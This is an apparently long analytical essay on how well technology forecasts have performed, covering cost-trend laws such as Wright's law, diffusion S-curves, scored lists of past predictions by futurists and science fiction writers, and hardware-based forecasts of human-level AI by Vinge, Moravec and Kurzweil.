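A forecast of solar module prices up to 2030, based on 33 years of price changes, put the chance that a module would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent. A second forecast compared solar with a hypothetical rival that starts at a third of the price and has no price trend. In the median forecasts, solar becomes cheaper than the rival after about 11 years. But if the rival's price is as noisy as solar's, solar has only about a 71 percent chance of being cheaper after 20 years, so a planner who looked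 only at the two trend lines would be much too confident.

### Wright's law

The random-walk model treats progress as a matter of time passing. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright related cost to production instead. Wright's law is

*C* = *aX*ᵇ,

where *C* is the cost of a unit, *X* is cumulative production (all the units made so far), *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* is a negative number. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2ᵇ, known as the learning rate. If *b* is −0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. The usual explanation is that people get better at making things by making them.

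Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to compare six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the general form of Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time, close behind. A law based on annual production did worse over short periods. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so forecast accuracy depends much more on the technology than on which of the better laws is used.

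Moore's law and Wright's law do about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that cost changes as e^(μ*t*) and cumulative production *X* grows as e^(*rt*). Substituting for *t* makes cost proportional to *X*^(μ/*r*), which is Wright's law with *b* = μ/*r*. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, measured μ = −0.121 and *r* = 0.318 for solar modules. The ratio is −0.38, which corresponds to a learning rate of 23 percent, and they got the same value when they estimated *b* directly.

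They also ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, using actual future production for Wright's law, which no real forecaster would know. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. Adding up all past production smooths out the good and bad years. If production grows by about 10 percent a year, the yearly growth of the cumulative total has only about 5 percent of the variance of production growth. The total then grows at an almost constant rate, so the data can hardly show whether cumulative production or time matters. An earlier test, which Alberth published in 2008, found Wright's law far better, so the question is not fully settled.

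Whether higher production drives costs down matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise a new technology. If it does, a subsidy will make the technology cheaper sooner, but if costs fall with time anyway, the government could wait. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal link. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, which would produce the same correlation between production and costs, and other researchers have found technologies that improved a lot before anyone was producing them commercially.

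### Forecasting how widely a technology will spread

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of how many people use a technology, rather than what it costs. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, they collected the growth records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The S-curves had very similar shapes, so they used this similarity to forecast each technology's growth from its early record. The forecasts were typically within a factor of two of what happened, even when they were made decades ahead and the technology had reached only 5 percent of its eventual level.

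That is impressive, but all 120 technologies reached maturity. A young technology may already be close to its limit, or people may soon abandon it. The range for an individual forecast can also be very wide. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90 percent range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference. Their median is about 85, similar to all the useful energy people consume now.

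Forecasters who expect growth to level off often expect it too soon. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) showed that the usual ways of fitting an S-curve tend to put its ceiling too low, sometimes even when the data cover 30 percent of the curve. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) found that many results from recent models forecasting limits to solar and wind growth were not robust, and that neither technology had clearly left its exponential path. So people who expect steep growth to slow, like those in Harvey and Reimers's experiments, may be wrong mainly about when it will happen.

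Extrapolation can also overestimate how fast a technology will spread. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond assumed that solar energy would keep growing by 42.5 percent a year, its average since 1983, and that total energy use would keep growing by 2.6 percent. At the time, solar supplied 0.22 percent of the world's energy, so at those rates it would supply 20 percent in 13.7 years, by 2027. In 2024 it supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its energy. At 30 percent annual growth, solar would have taken about 19 years to reach 20 percent.

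Farmer and Lafond warned that this was only an extrapolation, that they had no good error estimates for it, and that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. They added that a similar forecast for nuclear power in 1980 would have been far too optimistic. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are regularities, not laws, and that careless use of them can turn uncertain and politically contested changes into "stories of inevitability".

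### When trends break

Unlike a shock, which moves a cost up or down, a structural break changes the trend itself. For example, the cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise in about 1980. Farmer and Lafond did not build breaks into their model, but their data contained several, so the hindcast errors include the effects of those breaks. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

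If the trend in the worked example broke and the cost stopped falling the day after the forecast, the cost twenty years later would still be at 100 percent of its old level, compared with a median forecast of 14 percent. That is above the range for independent shocks, which ended at 87 percent, but inside the wider range, which ended at 168 percent, so the wider range covers even a complete halt for a technology that improves at this pace.

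With the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, and 20 years of data, the model's median forecast is that the cost of transistors will fall by a factor of about 22,000 in 20 years. An immediate halt would be almost five standard deviations from that forecast, which makes it practically impossible under the model. Yet engineers can't keep shrinking transistors forever, because transistors are made of atoms. The model's estimate of noise comes from the period when the trend held, so it gives very little information about what might end the trend.

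A forecaster has to look at how a technology works to find the limit to its improvement. When Farmer and Lafond wrote, fuel made up about 40 percent of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal was not falling. A typical plant turned about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even a very large improvement in efficiency would only halve the fuel needed, and engineers could do that only once. The cost of solar modules, by contrast, had been halving about every seven and a half years. Baumgärtner similarly broke down the costs of solar and wind power and concluded that solar will probably get cheaper still, but wind may soon reach its lowest possible cost.

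### Which technologies leave a record

The hindcasts cover technologies for which somebody happened to publish figures. Of the 53 in Farmer and Lafond's test, 39 were what they classed as chemicals, including plastics and metals. Much of this data came from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those records therefore stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the price of oil, the raw material for many of these products. It would be useful to know how the forecasts would have done over the next ten years.

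Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken figures for both cost and production, which ruled out any invention that failed after three years. Lafond and colleagues, who took most of their data from earlier studies of learning curves, acknowledge that their data set probably has a "strong sample bias". The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about products that people have made and sold for years, but much weaker evidence about a new product that may never find buyers.

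Forecasters also have more choices to make when a technology is young. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) studied electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial kinds, alkaline and membrane, need different materials and factories. Suppose that total production rises eightfold, with a learning rate of 20 percent, and that every new machine is alkaline. If both kinds share one learning curve, the cost of membrane machines falls by 49 percent, even though no more of them have been built. If each kind has its own curve, the cost of membrane machines doesn't fall. Atouife and Jenkins found that plausible choices of this sort, including whether Western and Chinese makers learn from each other, lead to widely different forecasts.

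### What a trend can and cannot replace

Where a long record exists, extending it has advantages over imagining the future. A forecaster in 1980 would have had to foresee decades of changes in materials and factories to picture how solar modules would become cheap. Someone extending the price trend didn't need to know any of that. How vivid the result seems doesn't affect the calculation, and hindcasts show roughly how far to trust it. Baumgärtner cites several studies in which statistical models forecast better than the alternatives, including expert surveys, when the question was well defined and there was enough data. These results also partly answer Popper, since a trend can be useful without being a law if people know how often such trends have failed.

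Extrapolating a trend requires past data. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies Wright's law to fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built commercially. Analysts therefore have to estimate both the cost of the first plant and the learning rate by judgment, and the formula only calculates later costs from those estimates. There would be even less basis for extrapolating to a molecular assembler, since a cost trend can't show that a machine is physically possible.

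A cost curve also doesn't show what people will do with the product. Even the product being priced can change, as Nagy and colleagues point out, because a transistor on a modern chip performs very differently from an early one sold separately. A trend can still help forecasters estimate when a use that somebody has already thought of will become practical. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a study of the breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* picked, suggests watching how new technologies become economically feasible, often through steady improvements in components such as chips. Someone who has imagined a pocket video telephone can try to estimate when its chips will be cheap enough. But chip prices would not have given anyone the idea, and even with a perfect forecast of telephone charges, Preece would not have known whom people would want to call.

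## How past lists of technology predictions scored

Most predictions about technology are expectations that a new thing will exist by a certain date, rather than extensions of a measured trend. The best-known list of such predictions that researchers have scored is in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. One table lists 100 innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

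### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list after its deadline had passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the method. Eight experts separately rated each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 "just wrong", and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 predictions met that standard.

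The panel gave its highest ratings to cheap, high-capacity worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and lasers with many uses. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation (which Kahn and Wiener listed twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years), nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

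The averaging rule has some odd effects. If seven experts give a prediction a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the prediction fails, even though all but one of them think it came true. If four experts give it a 1 and four give it a 3, the average is 2 and it passes, even though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser guesses that a better statistic would not change the overall result much, which seems right, but 45 percent is only a rough figure.

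Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to happen before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these opinions. Muehlhauser concludes that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true and were hugely overconfident.

Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, on which Kahn and Wiener thought that 90 to 95 percent of the items each had a "great likelihood" of, say, 65 to 90 percent. They would then have expected roughly 60 to 85 successes, which was still overconfident. He rejects this reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. The top of that range is 83 percent, so he infers that they put every item on the main list above 83 percent. That inference is a little strict,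 because one list can be less likely than another overall without every item on it being less likely.

### Why computing did better

Albright also divided the predictions into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computing and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. He argues that computers and communications equipment were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could see where those trends were heading. He recommends looking for similar trends today.

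He arrived at this explanation after seeing the scores, so it needs support from other lists. Kott and Perconti (2018) provide some in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel, and had ten senior scientists working for the US Army score them from 0 to 1. The 38 predictions about handling information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical things, such as vehicles and guns, averaged 0.65, and those about weapons used against visible targets averaged only 0.50.

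Kott and Perconti think the reasons for this difference are far from obvious. One possible reason is that almost everyone who makes such a list predicts that things *will* happen, so even with little foresight, an optimist will score well in any field that happens to advance quickly. Computing advanced quickly, and people who expected a lot from it were usually right.

This is compatible with Albright's explanation, since a visible trend would have justified the optimism. But someone who had learned from the trends would have been bold about computers and cautious about everything else, whereas Kahn and Wiener put hibernation and cheap communication on the same list of very likely innovations. The difference between the fields is a useful lesson for later forecasters, but it is not much evidence that Kahn and Wiener had noticed that difference themselves.

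### Scores from 14 to 76 percent

Other researchers have marked other lists, and their results are very far apart:

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | A panel's average rating put it among those that had come true by 2000 | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | It happened close to the predicted date | 14% at 11 years or more |
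| Mullins | 423 | It happened close to the predicted date | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | It existed somewhere by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

The second row comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), and the third from *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins, who had also worked on the earlier study, took her forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. The technology forecasts scored 37 percent, about the same as the rest.

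In both studies, a prediction counted as correct only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. If someone in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

Kott and Perconti were much more lenient. They counted a technology as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use by 2020, however early. They reasoned, fairly, that whether an army adopts a weapon depends on wars and politics, which a technology forecaster shouldn't have to predict. They describe their 76 percent as far higher than Fye's 14 percent, but they mostly measured whether people could build the technology, while Fye and Mullins measured whether forecasters got the date right.

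The score rises to 81 percent if every prediction that earned at least half marks counts as correct, and to 89 percent if it is enough that researchers had made significant advances and were still working on the idea. The 89 percent figure is hard to take seriously as a measure of accuracy, because research on an idea can continue simply because an army keeps paying for it.

Kott and Perconti were hard on the forecasters in one respect, because they changed predictions that a technology might be available if research went well into flat statements that it would be. Some predictions on their list also contradict each other, so they could not all earn full marks. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on vehicles or aircraft, while others expected an aircraft with a laser that could shoot down another aircraft.

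### Whether long forecasts are worse

The studies also differ on whether longer-range forecasts succeed less often. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones. Mullins found no such drop, with success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 34 percent at 11 to 20 years, and 37 percent beyond 20 years.

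Part of the explanation is that the 30 percent rule is easier to satisfy over longer periods. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven years, counting both ends, while a 30-year forecast has one of 19 years. Mullins calculated how often a random guess would land in the window, assuming that the event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period. Her figures for guesses can be set beside her results:

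| Length of forecast | Random guess | Actual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12% | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 13% to 22% | 34% |
| More than 20 years | 23% to 38% | 37% |

The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, but the longest ones did little or no better than guessing. So Mullins's results also suggest that long forecasts are less reliable, although she reports that accuracy did not differ between time frames.

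The comparison is unfair to the forecasters in one way, because the imaginary guesser knows that the event will happen and only has to pick the year. Real forecasters also had to pick events that would happen, and most of their misses came from picking events that didn't. Of the 423 events, 187 had not happened when Mullins checked, 84 had happened outside the window, and 152 had happened inside it. The forecasters had the date about right for 64 percent of the events that did happen.

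### Trends and experts

Mullins also compared methods. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49 percent of the time, scenarios 31 percent, and expert opinion 17 percent. This fits the good results of statistical models in the hindcasts of cost trends, but the comparison is weak because it draws on so few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Almost half of the successful trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, and populations change slowly. The success rates may reflect differences between those documents, or between their subjects, more than differences between methods.

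She concludes that every method beat a random guess, but her test doesn't show this. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence against that. Failing to find such evidence doesn't prove the assumption. The experts' 17 percent was below the 21 percent she calculated for a guess across all lengths of forecast, while the trend forecasts were clearly above it.

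Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but that more of the events predicted by experts eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Wilbur Wright, who was badly wrong about when people would fly, would fit this pattern. Mullins's figures contradict it. Only 19 of the 58 events in her expert forecasts had happened, compared with 52 of 78 in the trend forecasts. But her expert forecasts come almost entirely from one report, so the question remains open.

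### Three science fiction writers

The people who made these lists were mostly professional analysts. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well people predict the future if they simply like thinking about it. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb scored only predictions from their essays, interviews and other nonfiction. The three were famous for their stories, so Karnofsky had not picked them for having predicted well.

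In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Right, leaving out unclear | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs as well as to see each other, and that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly predicted that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London, but he wrongly predicted that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

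Karnofsky considers Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. In Arb's own account, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky notes that people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish mainly because they were so confident. He therefore accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but not that they had nothing useful to offer.

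That distinction is sensible, but the percentages support it only if the predictions were hard to make. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on. Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Asimov and Clarke therefore did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on their predictions as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect. This may be chance, because the numbers are small. But the raters also knew which predictions had come true, and that can easily make those predictions look more daring.

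Most of the predictions had no clear deadline, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. An undated prediction might therefore count as wrong because it missed a deadline the writer never set.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both found, and was generally harsher. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not fully independent.

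### Luu's harsher marking

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion in September 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Others had made too few precise predictions to score.

Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who marks his predictions. His admirers count 127 of 147, or 86 percent, as correct or nearly so. Luu's figure of 7 percent comes from a list that one of those admirers had cited as evidence. Karnofsky reports that volunteers who marked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the others by almost three to one. Luu objects to counting "weakly true" as a success.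 The lists are not identical, but their differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 7 and 86 percent.

Luu's figures can also be fragile. He read only about half of Kaku's book, and he says that giving one prediction full instead of half marks would raise Kaku's score from 3 to 6 percent. The score must therefore be based on about 17 predictions, one of them half right.

For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as good predictors. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu was also impressed by internal memos from Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. He concluded that accurate predictors know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one or two big ideas to everything.

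This is plausible, and Luu's examples of shallow reasoning are convincing. Dixon, for instance, was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly inferred that homes would have many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Luu's comparison is still weak evidence, as he partly admits, because he chose the good predictors for their good results. Yegge was also looking less far ahead than most of the futurists. A fair test would pick experts and futurists before anyone knew their results and give them the same questions.

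### What a percentage leaves out

Karnofsky and Luu can't say what a good score would have been, and neither can Muehlhauser for Kahn and Wiener's list. He would have liked a 1967 poll in which other experts estimated the chance of each innovation. Without such a baseline, a score of 45 percent could reflect very different levels of skill. A forecaster who lists 50 things with a 90 percent chance each and 50 impossible ones will get about 45 right without telling anyone anything new. Getting 45 right out of 100 things that every expert considered very unlikely would show remarkable foresight.

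Kott and Perconti mention a study with a rough baseline. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years and that the other nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least that well only about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably had some skill, though 18 predictions is a small sample.

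Kahn and Wiener's book would allow a similar check. It lists 100 very likely innovations, 25 less likely ones, and ten radical possibilities that they did not believe would happen by 2000. Scoring all three lists the same way would show whether Kahn and Wiener could tell likely innovations from unlikely ones, even if all their probabilities were too high.

Vague wording makes every score less certain. Mullins had to draw up a dictionary in which "several" meant 4 to 10, "soon" meant within five years and "significant" growth meant more than 15 percent. "Probably" and "will" both counted as firm predictions, so a forecaster who wrote "probably" to mean a 70 percent chance would get no credit for expecting to be wrong three times in ten. Her team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that had seemed clear enough to assess. Some predictions were worded so loosely that existing technology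 already seemed to fulfil them. The 1964 RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

Vagueness also helps people remember hits and forget misses. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right has 20 successes to advertise, and few readers will look up the other 480. Some of the successes may not be real. Admirers credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he expected a future accounting system to measure wealth as energy, and computers use energy to produce bitcoins. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so quoting only the correct prediction could make him look prescient. Asimov was more candid. Big Issue reports that he disclaimed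 any gift of prophecy and told people about his story *Everest*, which predicted that nobody would climb the mountain and was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had climbed it.

The lists leave out developments that nobody predicted, so these failures don't lower any score in this section. An army that correctly expects 60 new weapons can still lose to one it never thought of. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps their study's most serious limitation.

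### Fiction about AI

Arb left out the writers' stories, but *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) compared novels, stories and films with how AI had developed by November 2026. Yu scored each work on 15 features, grouped under how people built AI, what it could do and how people used it.

Ted Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came first with 65 points. Its characters spend years teaching and correcting digital creatures that a company sells as companions. Then the company fails, and the owners have to find money to move their creatures to a newer platform. Yu thinks Chiang predicted the teaching and the business problems very well but did not foresee that developers would train one huge language model on an enormous amount of text.

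Heinlein came fourth with *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). In the novel, a computer can help to run a revolution but can't tell which jokes are funny, so two people rate jokes for it until it learns. This is quite close to how developers now use human ratings to train language models. The result is surprising because Heinlein had by far the worst record in Arb's study. Perhaps he imagined better when he had to make a machine behave consistently through a whole novel than when asked for a forecast. But Yu looked for resemblances, while Arb marked statements right or wrong, so the two scores are not comparable.

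Yu's ranking also has the bias of remembered hits, since he searched famous works for ones that matched. With enough stories, some will resemble whatever happens. The second-ranked work, by Ken Liu, dates from 2020, three years after researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even so, the top five works all scored zero for AI that makes research discoveries. Yu found nothing from before 2017 that clearly described the transformer's main mechanism, or the rapid move from popular chatbots to agents that find new mathematical results.

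He doesn't hold this against the writers, because he agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes and does not predict. One can still defend fiction as a way of thinking about breaks from trend, which extrapolation leaves out by design. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, makes a similar case for scenarios. Defence planners don't need to agree on the probability of an attack before preparing for it, if it is plausible and would be disastrous, and the review recommends treating forecasts of human-level AI the same way.

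A story can raise a possibility that no trend line contains. But a reader in 2010 had many stories about AI to choose from, and no way of knowing that Chiang's novella would turn out to be the closest. Planners who look to stories for possibilities still need other evidence to decide which to fund.

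## Computing as the model for all technical progress

Forecasters have often used computing, the field Kahn and Wiener forecast most accurately, as the standard for how fast other technologies will improve. Before computers existed, at least one historian used coal in the same way.

### Henry Adams and the power of coal

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams measured the progress of society by the power the world got from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of this growth came from better engines. Engines in 1900 got three to four times more power from each ton than engines had in 1840, so on his own figures the tonnage doubled only about every 14 or 15 years. He checked the ten-year rate against steamships. In 1905 passengers could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000 horsepower,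 and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

Up to this point, Adams was describing a measured trend. He then applied the same rate to temperatures and other forces, for which he had no figures. He also guessed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and proposed a similar law for the human mind. He expected that by 2000 all Americans would have learned to control power without limit.

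In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, finished in January 1909, Adams tried to date the next changes. He compared thought to water, which turns suddenly from ice to liquid to steam, and assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. The "mechanical" phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An "electric" phase would then last about 17 years and an "ethereal" one about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025. He also assumed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before, so a starting value of 6 gives 36, then 1,296, then about 1.7 million. On a graph, the twentieth century would look like "a straight line to infinity". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, combine the 1921 and 2025 dates into one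 prediction for "by or before" 2025, but Adams's main date was 1921.

Adams's dates depend on his choice of years as the unit of time. If he had counted the same 300 years as 3,600 months, the square root would give an electric phase of 60 months, or five years. Counting in decades would give about 55 years. Adams called the formula an experiment and invited physicists to replace it. Other writers of the time shared its underlying idea that social and physical energy are equivalent, as Hatch notes in *History, Science, and Metaphor*.

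The coal trend didn't last. World coal output has grown about twelvefold since 1900, whereas doubling every ten years would have multiplied the power from coal by more than 5,000. Power stations now get more power from each ton of coal, but that closes only a small part of the gap. Adams expected new forces to take over from coal. Oil, gas and nuclear power did add to the energy supply, but the world's total energy use has still grown only about fifteenfold.

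### From faster chips to thinking machines

The modern version of the argument starts from computer hardware. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set it out in two premises:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so that within several decades more processing power than a human brain has will be cheap.
2. Once such power is cheap, people will probably develop software with broadly human-level abilities within two decades.

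If both are true, there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady trend in hardware, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected recursive self-improvement to then carry progress out of human control, a point he called the Singularity. Because he expected the software to be tricky, he thought that thinking machines would arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He also acknowledged that he could be wrong, since some participants in a 1992 workshop thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave computers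 ten billion times too weak.

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to put a number on the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, whose work he could compare with robot vision:

- The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points.
- A robot needs about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.
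- Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion.

Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He gave the retina an area of less than one square centimetre, but it is about eleven, and correcting this would cut his estimate at least tenfold. If computing power doubles every year, as he thought it then did, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years. This is why such forecasts can look robust. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that his estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s. From the mid-1980s on, his date for affordable hardware stayed between 2020 and 2030.

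Moravec also had an answer for people who pointed to fifty years of disappointing AI research. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had only about a million instructions a second throughout, because their budgets shrank as computers got cheaper. When their machines improved in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. If he was right, the slow progress before then was little evidence of how hard AI was.

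Ray Kurzweil (2001) made the broadest claim, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He accepted that every technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he pointed out that chips were already the fifth way of building computers, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one approach neared its limit, another took over. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 could buy in 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years at first and every year by the end.

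This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the limits of one kind of chip must end the growth of computing. But continued growth depends on a successor arriving on time and improving just as fast. Even if each of the four handovers up to then had only an 80 percent chance of going smoothly, all four would go smoothly 41 percent of the time. Energy also had a succession of new sources after coal, but they did not keep up coal's growth rate.

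Kurzweil explained the growth with a simple model. Let *W* be people's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to *W*, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power. Then

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*,

and *W* grows exponentially. (It grows faster still if spending on computers also rises.) The model leaves out the possibility that new knowledge gets harder to find. If the right-hand side were *k*√*W*, knowledge would eventually grow only as the square of time. There is some evidence that the work does get harder. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, engineers kept doubling the capacity of hardware only by putting more and more effort into design.

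Moravec's forecast that a home computer would do 100 trillion calculations a second before 2030 was about right. A graphics card that Nvidia began selling for $1,600 in 2022 does about 80 trillion ordinary calculations a second, and several hundred trillion of the less precise kind that neural networks use. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion a second by around 2023, which was at least tens of times too high. Computing kept improving after the date he gave for the end of Moore's law, but the doubling time got longer, whereas he had predicted it would get shorter.

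### Nordmann's critique

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked this way of thinking in *Singular Simplicity*, denying that technology in general was accelerating. The usual evidence was a chart showing productivity rising sharply after 1750, which he attributed to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour. He granted that Moore's law had predicted the progress of chips very well, but argued that this was partly because chipmakers had adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. Moravec similarly says that companies that fell behind the expected pace lost business. Biologists and brain scientists had no such plan, yet enthusiasts had applied the curve to their fields as well.

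Nordmann also offered an explanation of why experts went along with this. A project that combines chips, cells and brains is too broad for anyone to check all of it, so the engineer has to trust the physiologist and the physiologist the engineer. Each would be sceptical of an extraordinary claim in their own field, but they have little reason to challenge one another when they are applying for money together. That is plausible, though he gives no cases. (He had a further complaint, that such visions distract people from the moral problems of existing technology.)

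His main example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002, he wrote, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute using brain signals alone, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters. Enthusiasts reasoned that if progress continued at this rate, such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they had ignored the real limit, the great concentration it took to send each bit. Overcoming that would require a much better understanding of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

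"This rate" could mean two things. If devices gained 9.5 bits a minute every year, they would reach 173 by 2020. If they instead became 20 times faster every four years, they would reach 40 × 20^3.5, or about 1.4 million. At Nordmann's eight bits to a letter, the best devices compare with these forecasts as follows:

| Year | Straight line (bits a minute) | Constant growth factor | Best devices |
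|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2020 | 173 | 1.4 million | about 720 |
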